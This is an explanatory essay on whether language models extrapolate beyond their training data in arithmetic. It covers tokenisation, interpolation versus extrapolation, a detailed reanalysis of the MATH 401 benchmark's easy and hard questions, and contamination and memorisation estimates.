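# Easy and Hard Arithmetic as a Test of Whether Language Models Extrapolate Beyond Their Training Data

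## What it means for a language model to go beyond its training data

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. Its developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run an enormous body of text through it. At each position, the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece of text that came next. Large models can add, although nobody writes the rules of addition into them. Researchers have used this ability to study whether a model can only repeat and recombine what its training text contained, or can also solve problems that lie outside that text.

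A model can go beyond its training data in several senses, and it may do so in one but not another. This makes arithmetic a less reliable test than it seems. The training text of any large model surely contains 5 + 9 = 14, and it almost surely lacks the sum of any two particular twelve-digit numbers. A model that gets the small sum right and the large one wrong may still have gone beyond its data in some sense, and a model that gets both right may not have done so in every sense.

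The pretraining distribution is the mix of text a model learned from, including how often each kind of content occurs. A problem is in-domain if it resembles the training data and out-of-domain if it does not. These labels are useful only if we specify what counts as resemblance. For example, an arithmetic problem can be the same length as those in the training data but require a method that does not appear there.

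### How a model receives a sum and answers it

A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into units called tokens before the model processes it. Many tokenisers build their tokens by merging character sequences that occur often in a sample of text, which splits numbers haphazardly. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, 710 might have its own token while 711 had none, as Singh and Strouse explain in *Tokenization counts* (2024). Later models split numbers more consistently. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left, while Meta's first Llama models use one token per digit. Newer models still use both schemes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), by Bie, Dick and colleagues, reports three-digit groups in GPT-5, strong signs of them in Claude Opus 4.1, and signs of single-digit tokens in Gemini 2.5. *Value-Aware Numerical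 Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen models among those that use single-digit tokens.

How a number is cut into tokens can affect whether a model adds it correctly. GPT-4 receives 8302080 as 830, 208 and 0, and must write the answer to 8302080 + 3529456 as 118, 315 and 36. The first token of the answer then covers different decimal places from the first token of either number being added. Commas force the cuts into the usual places, giving 8, 302 and 080. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, Singh and Strouse found that commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the familiarity of commas doesn't explain the improvement. The sums were equally new to the model in both formats, so a model can fail on a long sum for reasons that have little to do with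 whether the sum is new.

Once it has the tokens, a model can produce an answer in one of three settings. In the answer-only setting, it must give the result straight away. Bie and colleagues used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." This is hard because models write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on all the digits after it. For example, the answer to 499 + 500 starts with 9, but the answer to 499 + 501 starts with 1. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, state as a lemma that any procedure that outputs the highest digit first needs access to all the digits of both operands from the start. Token size also matters. As *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out, a model with three-digit tokens has to work out a short answer in a single pass through the network, whereas a model with single-digit tokens needs to work out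 only one digit per pass.

With a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, for instance "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1". Each step then needs only two digits and a carry.

A model with a tool can write a short program or call a calculator, and ordinary software then does the sum. Bie and colleagues tested seven configurations on numbers of up to 100 digits, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution avoided a large drop in accuracy. Its remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or miscopying the tool's result. A correct answer produced this way is not evidence that anything the network learned about addition extends to longer numbers. A score on long sums is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, such as whether the model had a tool.

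### Inside and outside the range of the data

Someone who has measured the level of a river at nine and at eleven o'clock can estimate the level at ten, which is interpolation, or at three in the afternoon, which is extrapolation. The standard way to carry this over to examples described by more than one number uses the convex hull. For points on a flat board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. In general, a point $x$ lies in the hull of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if it is a weighted average of them:

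$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1.$$

A model interpolates when its input lies inside the convex hull of its training data, and extrapolates otherwise. This definition looks promising for sums. If we represent $a + b$ as the point $(a, b)$ and train a model on numbers up to 999, the hull is a square that contains 347 + 285 but not 48,213 + 17,906.

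Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the definition breaks down when it takes many numbers to describe an example. They start from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is below. As a rough guide, that threshold is about 50 points in 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion in 100. A new point falls outside the hull if it is farther out than every earlier point in some direction, and with enough dimensions there is nearly always such a direction. They conclude that new points almost never fall inside the hull above roughly 100 dimensions.

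Their image experiments show the same pattern. They randomly picked some of the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to represent an image internally. With 10 of these numbers, at least 90% of test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for two collections of photographs. Networks still classify images outside the hull well, so being outside it cannot be what makes a problem hard.

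Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate all the time. A network's internal description of images could be compressed to eight or even four numbers with almost no loss of accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images did lie inside the hull. Even so, distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much better than hull membership did. The two papers therefore agree that the hull is a poor guide to when networks succeed, although they disagree about whether networks interpolate.

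An even simpler objection for arithmetic is that whether a sum counts as extrapolation depends on how we describe it, and the sum itself does not determine which description to use. A model receives digits or groups of digits, with no direct access to magnitudes. Suppose we describe each digit by ten switches, exactly one of them on. Every sum is then a corner of a many-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners, which is why Balestriero and colleagues use the corners of a cube as a test case. Under that description, 347 + 285 counts as extrapolation even if the training set contains every other three-digit sum, although it was interpolation in the $(a, b)$ plane.

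Studies of arithmetic mostly define interpolation and extrapolation by the number of digits instead. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), for example, uses "interpolation" for training and testing models on numbers of up to 60 digits, and "extrapolation" for training on up to 50 digits and testing on 60. In this looser sense, a model interpolates when it answers a new problem within the range of its training examples, and extrapolates when it answers one outside that range.

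### Three senses of "new"

Even "outside the range" lumps together things that are worth keeping apart. A problem can be new to a model in at least these ways:

- It is an *unseen item* if it never occurred in training, although other problems of its size and kind did.
- It is an *out-of-range item* if it is longer or larger than any problem of its kind in training. Staying correct on longer problems goes by the name of length generalisation.
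- It calls for an *unpractised procedure* if the training data never demonstrated the method of calculation it needs.

Children learn to add numbers column by column. In column $i$, counting from the right, they add the two digits and the incoming carry to get $s_i = a_i + b_i + c_i$. They write down the remainder of $s_i$ after division by 10, and carry 1 if $s_i$ is 10 or more. There are only 200 cases to know, because each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry is either 0 or 1.

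Lee and colleagues trained a small model, with 10.6 million parameters, only on 10,000 sums of one- to three-digit numbers, about 1% of the million or so possible pairs. If 347 + 285 is not among the training sums, it is an unseen item, but the model will probably get it right. It scored 87% on pairs kept out of training, and 99.97% when the training sums had their answers written backwards, last digit first. The model trained on backwards answers still scored about 100% when the researchers removed 500 of the thousand numbers from the training sums entirely and then tested it on those numbers.

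Adding 48,213 + 17,906 uses the same column method and the same 200 combinations of digit pair and carry, with two more columns. But the problem is outside the training range, and we should expect the model to fail because it already failed at four digits. One version, trained to write out its steps, was given 8465 + 3541, copied the operands as 846 and 351, and answered 1197 instead of 12006. Even when shown every correct intermediate step, it answered 1206. A model trained only on one-digit and three-digit sums also could not add two-digit numbers. Two digits is between the lengths it was trained on, so "range" has to mean something like "lengths that occurred in training", and a gap in the middle can do as much harm as an upper limit.

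Some models of this type avoid these failures. Much depends on how the network encodes the position of each digit. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing this encoding let models trained on five-digit numbers do fifteen-digit sums. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (Patriota, 2024) cites later work in which models trained on 20-digit numbers reached about 99% accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits.

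The final example is 347 + 285 again, but in base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The digits and the length of the numbers are the same, but the right answer is now 643 instead of 632. A model trained only on base-ten sums has had no examples of carrying at nine, so the problem requires an unpractised procedure, even if that exact string of digits was in the training set. The small model can't be tested on this problem because its vocabulary consists of ten digits, a plus sign, an equals sign and a line break, which can't express "use base nine". This kind of test requires a model that also handles ordinary language or can pick up a rule from examples. Base-nine experiments on such models come later.

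A model can also fail because a problem's layout is new, which none of the three senses covers. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny model on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, written in the style 49+07=056. The model got 92% of them right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra leading zero on each number, as in 049+007=0056. Lengthening the numbers in a sum also changes its layout, so a failure on long numbers may be partly due to the new layout.

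### Memorisation, interpolation and the case for arithmetic

Memorisation means that a model gives an answer because it stored that problem and its answer during training. A model that correctly answers 14 to 5 + 9 may have memorised the sum or calculated it, and we can tell which only if we know that the problem was absent from the training data. Lee and colleagues left some pairs of numbers out of the training data, and their model scored 99.97% on those pairs. Stored sums cannot explain that score, so the model was at least interpolating.

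Some ways of interpolating, though, are not much like adding, such as filling in a table. If a table has the entry $i + j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the entries at three corners of any rectangle determine the fourth. For example, 347 + 100 = 447, 200 + 285 = 485 and 200 + 100 = 300 together give 347 + 285 = 447 + 485 − 300 = 632. Lee and colleagues compared their model with a standard table-filling algorithm on two-digit sums, and both went from failure to near-perfect accuracy at around 1,500 known entries. However, the algorithm cannot add a number that appears in no known sum, because that number's row is empty, while their model could handle hundreds of such numbers.

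Another way is to store the 200 column cases and combine them. Shintani wrote a program that collects column cases from a random 80% of the two-digit sums and answers the remaining 20% perfectly. The same program scores zero when the split keeps certain pairs of final digits out of training. A random held-out set is therefore a weak test, because it rules out memorizing whole sums but not memorizing small parts of them.

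A model can't reliably solve new arithmetic problems by blending the answers to similar-looking ones. For example, 499 + 500 is 999 and 499 + 501 is 1000, so changing one digit of the question changes every digit of the answer. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, chose binary addition and multiplication for their experiments because jumps like this make smooth interpolation useless on new problems. This is one reason arithmetic is a suitable test of whether models go beyond their training data. In many other tasks, a model can give an answer roughly like those to similar problems, and a grader may not notice.

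The answers are also exact to the digit, so Bie and colleagues could distinguish carrying errors from shifted operands using the wrong answers alone. Problems are easy to generate and effectively unlimited. There are about $8 \times 10^{23}$ ordered pairs of twelve-digit numbers, far more than any training text could hold, so a pair drawn at random is almost certainly new to any model. And because one rule covers every length, a model that has learned the rule needs no additional facts to handle longer numbers.

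None of this shows whether a long sum is outside the range of a particular model's training data. The counting argument shows that a given twelve-digit sum is absent from the training text, but thousands of others may be in it. Researchers can check the training data of a small model trained in a laboratory, but they have to guess for a closed model, whose training data are not public. In *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) divided the questions of their benchmark, MATH 401, into easy and hard groups as a stand-in for questions inside and outside the training range. They conceded that they did not know which data were in-domain for the models they tested, especially ChatGPT.

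## MATH 401 and its easy and hard questions

MATH 401 is a set of 401 calculations that Yuan and colleagues, at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, put together in early 2023 to test how well the large models of the time could do arithmetic. They cared about this because a model that solves a word problem in steps has to get the arithmetic right at every step. One question is Euler's equation, $e^{i\pi} + 1 = 0$. The other 400 fall into sixteen groups of 25, and the researchers classed eight groups as easy and eight as hard.

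| Group | Questions | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add or subtract integers up to 10 | 5 + 9 | Easy |
| 2 | Add or subtract integers up to 100 | 21 + 97 | Easy |
| 3 | Add or subtract integers up to 1,000 | 721 − 847 | Easy |
| 4 | Add or subtract integers up to a trillion | 714637232158 − 667119914538 | Hard |
| 5 | Add or subtract integers from −10 to 10 | −1 + (−6) | Easy |
| 6 | Add or subtract decimals from −100 to 100 | −0.038 + 0.0092 | Easy |
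| 7 | Multiply integers up to 100 | 78 × 64 | Easy |
| 8 | Multiply decimals up to 10 | 5.0 × 0.09 | Easy |
| 9 | Multiply integers up to 100,000 | 45960 × 59693 | Hard |
| 10 | Divide integers up to 100 | 70 ÷ 61 | Hard |
| 11 | Raise an integer up to 10 to the power 2, 3 or 4 | 7⁴ | Easy |
| 12 | Raise a decimal to a decimal power between 2 and 4 | 2.242 to the power 3.7342 | Hard |
| 13 | Add, subtract or multiply with $e$ or π | $e$ + π | Hard |
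| 14 | Long expressions with brackets, integers up to 100 | (4 × 64) × (39 + 12) | Hard |
| 15 | Sines, cosines and tangents | sin(−3.75π) | Hard |
| 16 | Logarithms of integers up to 1,000, to base 2, $e$ or 10 | log₁₀(797) | Hard |

Euler's equation also counts as hard, which makes 200 easy questions and 201 hard ones. In one passage Yuan and colleagues swap the numbers of groups 10 and 11, but their scores fit only the order in the table. ChatGPT missed a fifth of the divisions and still scored 100% on the easy questions, so division can't be one of the easy groups.

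A program scored each reply by taking the last number in it, ignoring anything in parentheses, and comparing it with Python's answer rounded to four decimal places. The reply was correct if the two differed by less than 0.001. Because this tolerance is the same whatever the size of the answer, it is strict for some groups of questions and generous for others. A ten-digit product has to be right in every digit. A model could answer −0.0279 for −0.038 + 0.0092, which is −0.0288, and get the point despite being off by 3%. It would lose the point if it answered 1.15 for 70 ÷ 61, which is 1.1475. ChatGPT sometimes lost points on division by stopping at two decimals.

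These scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4, released two days before it was tested, got 100% on the easy questions and 67% on the hard ones. ChatGPT got 100% and 49%. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, got 92% and 22%, and Meta's LLaMA-65B got 52% and 5%. All four models did much worse on the hard questions, and Yuan and colleagues took this gap as evidence about extrapolation.

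### From hard questions to extrapolation

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion in two parts:

- A model can easily memorise arithmetic that its training text contains, but it has to extrapolate to do arithmetic that the text lacks.
- The easy questions may occur in the training text, or in the examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions.
- The hard questions contain big numbers, decimals or long expressions, which the training data are very unlikely to cover.
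- So right answers to easy questions may reflect interpolation, and right answers to hard questions must reflect extrapolation.

Because they didn't know the models' training data, they offered this only as an estimate. They concluded that ChatGPT did best on the hard questions and that all other models showed limited extrapolation. (Their own results put GPT-4 ahead of ChatGPT, so they probably wrote that sentence before they had tested GPT-4.)

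The "may" in the conclusion is unobjectionable because it leaves open whether a model memorised an answer or worked it out. The "must" claim is much stronger and depends on what counts as training data "covering" a question.

If containing a question means containing that exact question, the third premise is safe for big numbers. But a question that is absent in this sense is only an unseen item, and a model could answer it by interpolating among other sums of the same length. To show that the model must extrapolate, the training data would have to contain no twelve-digit sums or five-digit products at all, which would make the questions out-of-range items.

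Nobody outside the companies could check that, and there was some reason to doubt it, because large collections of machine-generated arithmetic were already public. The machine-learning library TensorFlow distributes one by Saxton, Grefenstette, Hill and Kohli, with 1,999,998 training questions, including multiplication questions. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained any model on it, but a training set that included such a collection would contain a great deal of arithmetic that no person had a reason to write down.

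### What the labels track

The second premise holds for the smallest numbers. There are only a few hundred ways to add or subtract two integers up to 10, and any large body of text must contain nearly all of them. *Goat* (2023), which describes a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, reports excluding a public benchmark's questions from the training data "as much as possible" but calls the overlap for small numbers unavoidable.

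It doesn't hold for group 6. If the decimals there run to four places, as 0.0092 does, there are about two million of them between −100 and 100, and about four trillion ordered pairs. The chance that −0.038 + 0.0092 appeared in a 2023 model's training text is tiny, yet the question is easy. Decimals are also one of the three marks of a hard question in the third premise. Groups 6, 8 and 12 all consist of decimals, but only group 12 is hard.

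Several hard groups have the opposite problem, in that they contain very few possible questions:

- Division of integers up to 100 allows at most 10,000 questions, about as many as the multiplications in group 7, which are easy.
- Logarithms of integers up to 1,000 in three bases allow about 3,000.
- An integer up to 10 combined with $e$ or π by addition, subtraction or multiplication allows fewer than a hundred.

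None of these has big numbers or long expressions. The answers do have decimals, but so do those in group 8. Printed tables have listed the logarithm of 797 for centuries, and a model could also get it by interpolating between the logarithms of 790 and 800, which are 2.8976 and 2.9031. Seven tenths of the way between them is 2.9015 to four places, which is the right answer. A model can therefore answer at least one hard question without extrapolating, and the same method would work for most of group 16.

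InstructGPT got 20 of the 25 division questions right, which is nearly half of its 43 or 44 correct answers on hard questions. Without the division group, its hard score would drop from 22% to about 13%. Leaving aside Euler's equation, LLaMA-65B got ten hard questions right, for a score of 5%: five with $e$ or π, two divisions, two from trigonometry and one long expression. It got none of the big-number questions right, and those are the kind that motivated the argument.

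An earlier experiment shows how to separate the features that distinguish hard questions from easy ones. *Reflection of Thought* (2022) reports a test of a GPT-3 model on bare expressions with up to four operands, integers below 10,000 and fewer than four decimals. The test used up to 50 expressions for each level of complexity. Accuracy fell with larger integers, more decimals and more operands. A design like this can show which features of a question go with failure, but not why, because every extra digit or operand makes a question both rarer in text and more work to answer.

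### Inside the "big numbers" score

MATH 401 contains one comparison in which the rarer questions take less work, but the results are pooled into a single score. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 48% on "big numbers" without listing the groups included. They are probably groups 4 and 9, which have 50 questions between them. If so, GPT-4 answered 24 correctly, and all 24 must be twelve-digit additions and subtractions, because it got every product in group 9 wrong.

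The score for addition and subtraction confirms this. Groups 1 to 6 have 150 questions, and GPT-4 answered all 125 of the easy ones correctly. If it also answered 24 of the other 25 correctly, its score would be 149 of 150, or 99.3%, which matches the published 99%. If "big numbers" had meant group 4 alone, 48% would be 12 of 25, and the score for addition and subtraction would have been 91%.

The other published percentages can be turned into counts in the same way:

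| Hard group (25 questions each) | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 4: twelve-digit sums and differences | 24 | 20 |
| 9: five-digit products | 0 | 0 |
| 10: division | 25 | 20 |
| 12: decimal powers | 0 | 0 |
| 13: $e$ and π | 25 | 16 |
| 14: long expressions | 24 | 17 |
| 15: trigonometry | 17 | 11 |
| 16: logarithms | 19 | 14 |

For GPT-4 these add up to 134. Adding the 200 easy questions and Euler's equation gives 335 of 401, or 83.54%, which matches GPT-4's published overall score.

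So the hard score of 67% is largely an average of groups GPT-4 could do and groups it could not do at all. The contrast between groups 4 and 9 is the most useful result in the benchmark. GPT-4 got 24 of 25 sums right in group 4 and none of the products in group 9, even though there are about $10^{24}$ possible sums and only about $10^{10}$ possible products. If novelty made questions hard, the sums should be at least as hard as the products.

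The amount of work is a better explanation. When two numbers are added, each digit of the answer depends on one column and a carry of 0 or 1. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products, and a digit in the middle of the answer depends on up to five of them plus a carry. The carries are also much larger. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, give the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column comes to 170 and 17 is carried to the next column. A model that has to answer straight away must do all this before it writes the first digit.

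The extra work in longer problems may not fully explain why models fail on them, though. *xVal* (2023), a paper on how to feed numbers to scientific models, cites a study by Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right, 4% of four-digit products and 0% of five-digit ones. The last figure agrees with the 0 of 25 in MATH 401. If each single-digit product had the same independent chance of going wrong, 59% accuracy on three-digit problems, which have nine such products, would imply about 39% on four-digit problems, which have sixteen. That is far above the actual 4%. Perhaps three-digit products are much more common in the training text. GPT-4 also uses one token for a three-digit number but two for a four-digit number, so tokenization could be part of the cause. These figures alone can't distinguish between the explanations.

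### What the wrong products look like

ChatGPT's wrong answers were closer to correct than one might expect from a model with nothing to go on outside its training data. For 71786 × 21638, it gave 1,551,402,068 instead of 1,553,305,468, an error of about 0.12%. That is far smaller than the 3% error that would pass in group 6.

The first three digits and the last two of ChatGPT's answer are correct, but a model can get them without carrying out the full multiplication. A rough estimate gives the first digits. The last two digits of a product depend only on the last two digits of each number, and here they come from 86 × 38 = 3268, a question of the easy kind in group 7. ChatGPT got the middle digits wrong, which require combining digits from across both numbers. Yuan and colleagues conclude only that ChatGPT wasn't using a calculator in this example.

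Newer and much smaller models make similar errors. Bolton and colleagues gave five of them 16,991 multiplication problems, the largest of which multiplied a three-digit number by a four-digit one. The wrong answers of Qwen3.5-2B, an Alibaba model, were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against 44.4% for random guessing. Llama and Gemma models of about the same size did no better than chance on this measure, so the pattern doesn't hold for language models in general, but at least one model's wrong answers contain a fair amount of correct information about the product.

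All of this is lost when replies are scored only as right or wrong. *Goat* reports that GPT-4 scored almost exactly zero on tasks with large numbers when the whole answer had to match, and adds a second score for the share of digits that are correct. ChatGPT's product above would get six out of ten if scored digit by digit.

Yuan and colleagues kept a second score too, the relative error

$$RE = \min\left(10, \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{\max(|y|, 1)}\right),$$

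where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the right one. It sometimes moved when accuracy did not. They put eight similar solved problems in front of each question for Galactica-120B, a model that Meta had trained on scientific text. Its accuracy stayed at 45.14%, while its average relative error fell from 1.3 to 0.42. The examples brought its answers closer overall without making more of them right. It is therefore too quick to read a low hard score as a sign that a model has learned nothing that carries over to larger problems.

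### Hard questions made of easy ones

A right answer to a hard question is no easier to interpret, as an example from group 14 shows. The training text of a 2023 model almost certainly lacked the expression (4 × 64) × (39 + 12). But a model that writes out its steps can calculate 4 × 64 = 256, then 39 + 12 = 51, and then 256 × 51. The first two steps are ordinary easy questions, and school textbooks teach the rule about doing brackets first, so only the combination is new.

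GPT-4 worked through all the long expressions step by step and got 24 of 25 right. ChatGPT got 17 right. It sometimes wrote out steps and sometimes answered immediately, and Yuan and colleagues observed that its immediate answers were very likely to be wrong. The difference between the two models on these expressions may therefore reflect how often they wrote out their work more than how far they could extrapolate.

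Decomposing an expression doesn't always produce easy questions, however. One expression in the group was (88 − 42) × (33 × 41) − (13 − 27). After three small steps, ChatGPT had to multiply 46 by 1353, which is beyond the limit of 100 in group 7. Under one prompt it correctly got 62,238, and a final answer of 62,252. Under another, its only mistake was writing 62,338 for the same product, which made its final answer 62,352. The final addition also went beyond the easy groups, where sums stop at 1,000, but ChatGPT did it correctly both times.

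The multiplication could be split further, into 40 × 1353 and 6 × 1353, and so on down to single digits. All of group 9 can be split this way, since long multiplication reduces 45960 × 59693 to 25 single-digit products and some additions. A model that did this reliably would score well on the group using only operations that its training text surely contains. It would still have to keep in order a longer calculation than any it might have seen in training, which one could reasonably call extrapolation in the number of steps. But we can infer little about that kind of extrapolation from the size of the operands unless we know whether the model wrote any steps.

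MATH 401's prompts neither required intermediate steps nor ruled them out, so a model could give only the answer to one question and use a chain of thought for the next. Under the plain prompt "Calculate:", ChatGPT answered simple questions directly and worked through long ones step by step.

### Prompts and the chat window

The researchers had no API access to GPT-4, so they typed questions into the chat website, which limited the number of requests. They therefore gave GPT-4 only the groups of questions in which ChatGPT had made mistakes. ChatGPT had missed at most one or two easy questions, so GPT-4's 100% on easy questions must rest largely on the plausible but untested assumption that it could answer whatever ChatGPT could.

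The two models also had different instructions. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was an accurate calculator and asked for four decimal places, while ChatGPT's easy and hard scores come from the bare prompt "Calculate:". When they gave ChatGPT the same instructions as GPT-4, its overall score stayed at 74%, but its score on questions with $e$ and π rose from 64% to 84%, while long expressions fell from 68% to 60% and addition and subtraction fell from 97% to 93%. ChatGPT had trouble with $e$ partly because, without the extra instructions, it treated $e$ as a variable. Failing 7 + $e$ for this reason shows that the model misread the question, not that it can't extrapolate.

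Asking ChatGPT to solve each equation step by step lowered its overall score from 74% to 66% and its score on logarithms from 56% to 28%. The scoring method may explain part of the drop. The program took the last number in a reply as the answer, and Yuan and colleagues note that ChatGPT's explanations could cause it to extract the wrong number.

The choice of prompt affected LLaMA-65B most. The model answered 28.43% of all questions correctly when the prompt was the LaTeX command that opens an equation, and 4.74% when it was "Calculate:". The published scores use the best prompt for each model, which is a fair way to look for ability. But if changing the prompt can change a score sixfold, with the same questions and training data, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the question lies outside what the model has learned.

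A chat website also makes it hard to rule out a calculator. For logarithms to base $e$ and 10, GPT-4 wrote that it was "using a calculator", but it got 25 products wrong, which suggests that it had none. Later users of the benchmark couldn't always rule out such tools. In *MathEval*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 52 models on 22 sets of mathematics problems, including MATH 401. WenXin 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 93.1% on the three arithmetic sets, against 80.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67.1% for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues suspect that WenXin owed its lead to arithmetic plugins, which they had not used for GPT-4.

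These averages don't separate easy questions from hard ones, and the old labels would be even less informative for newer models. Yuan and colleagues published all 401 questions in 2023, so the training data of any later model may contain 45960 × 59693 along with its answer.

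## Searching the training text for the test sums

Anyone who has a model's training text can check whether it contains a test sum. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 and reported the result in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI tested the model on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind, in the form "Q: What is 48 plus 76?" Solved examples came before each question, a method called few-shot prompting. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right. On three-digit problems, it got 80.2% of additions and 94.2% of subtractions right. Accuracy fell to 25–26% on four-digit problems and 9–10% on five-digit ones.

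The researchers then searched the training data for the three-digit problems. For 347 + 285, they would have looked for "347 + 285 =" and "347 plus 285". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions (0.8%) and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions (0.1%), and concluded that GPT-3 could have memorised only a trivial fraction of its correct answers. They also noticed that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was making mistakes in calculation rather than failing to recall a memorised answer.

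### What the search could miss

The two search patterns would miss some ways of writing a sum, including 347+285=632 without spaces, the same sum with its numbers swapped, "add 347 to 285", a column of figures in a bank statement, and a longer calculation such as 347 + 285 + 12. So the true number of matches was probably higher than 17.

The number of test sums in the training text would have to be far higher than the search found to change the conclusion. GPT-3 got about 1,604 of the 2,000 additions right. If it had memorised all of those, the search must have missed about 99 of every 100 additions that were in the training text. GPT-3 also did better on subtraction than on addition, although the search found fewer of the subtractions. This is the reverse of what we would expect from memorisation, unless the search was much worse at finding subtractions.

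So GPT-3 had not simply stored the answers, but it may still have been interpolating. The test numbers ran from 0 to 999, which allows a million ordered pairs. If 17 in 2,000 is typical, the training text contained about 8,500 of those pairs in the two forms searched for, though with such a small sample the number could be between 5,000 and 14,000. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on only 10,000 such sums, and it could then answer most pairs it had not seen. The comparison is loose, because GPT-3's sums were scattered through hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, and some matches for phrases like "347 plus 285" may not have included the answer. Still, the training text could have contained plenty of sums to interpolate between, even though the search found fewer than 1% of the test sums.

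The result also suggests that the absence of the exact sums doesn't explain why accuracy fell on longer numbers. The search found no match for about 99% of the three-digit additions, yet GPT-3 still got 80% right. At five digits the missing share can't have been much higher, but accuracy was about 10%. Something else must have changed between three digits and five, such as the number of similar examples, how the tokeniser split the numbers, or the amount of work each sum required.

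### Which tables of sums a model could memorise

For long numbers, arithmetic can replace the search. There are 90 two-digit numbers and so 8,100 ordered pairs of them. Each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100, which gives

$$P(n) = (9 \times 10^{\,n-1})^2 = 81 \times 10^{\,2(n-1)}$$

pairs of $n$-digit numbers. We can compare this with the size of the training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model whose developers published its training data, gives 5.9 trillion tokens for the main stage of training. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models had 36 trillion. A typical recent figure is therefore around $10^{13}$.

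A second limit is the model's storage capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. They found that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The answer to a three-digit sum is one of about 1,800 numbers, so storing it independently of the others takes about 11 bits. Storing the whole three-digit table this way would take about 2.4 million parameters. The table below gives estimates for other lengths and assumes ten tokens for each written sum, which is too few for the longest ones.

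| Digits in each number | Ordered pairs | Tokens to write out every sum | Parameters to store every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 81,000 | 17,000 |
| 3 | 810,000 | 8.1 million | 2.4 million |
| 4 | 81 million | 810 million | 320 million |
| 5 | 8.1 billion | 81 billion | 39 billion |
| 6 | 810 billion | 8.1 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| 12 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |

A model with seven billion parameters could store every sum of two-, three- or four-digit numbers, although the four-digit table would use nearly 5% of its capacity. It could not store the five-digit table. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could in principle have stored the five-digit table, but only if sums had made up about a quarter of its training text. The six-digit table, written out, would take up most of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Morris and colleagues measured models of up to 1.5 billion parameters,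 so the figures in the storage column are extrapolations for larger models, but an error of a factor of two or three would move the limit by less than one digit.

Twelve-digit numbers are far from both limits. A corpus of $10^{13}$ tokens made up entirely of twelve-digit sums would hold about a trillion of them, and would have about a 1 in 800 billion chance of including a randomly chosen one. Yet a thousandth of that corpus could hold a billion twelve-digit sums, so a random one can be an unseen item without being an out-of-range item.

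The calculation also assumes that the test sum is random, but people write some sums more often than others. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99,999,999 for 12345678 + 87654321, but gave the same answer for 12345678 + 8765432, which equals 21,111,110. The paper's guess is that the first sum appears on many web pages and GPT-3 had memorised it. One right answer to a long sum with a conspicuous pattern is therefore very weak evidence of extrapolation.

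### Frequent and infrequent numbers

Even when a sum is absent from the training text, the numbers in it may be more or less common there. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied whether this affects accuracy. They used GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, because its training text, the Pile, was public. They counted how often each number occurs in this 800-gigabyte collection of English documents, then asked GPT-J to multiply or add pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50.

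Their main measure is the performance gap. They ranked the first numbers by frequency, computed the model's average accuracy for each over all the second numbers, and took

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent 10\%}) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent 10\%}).$$

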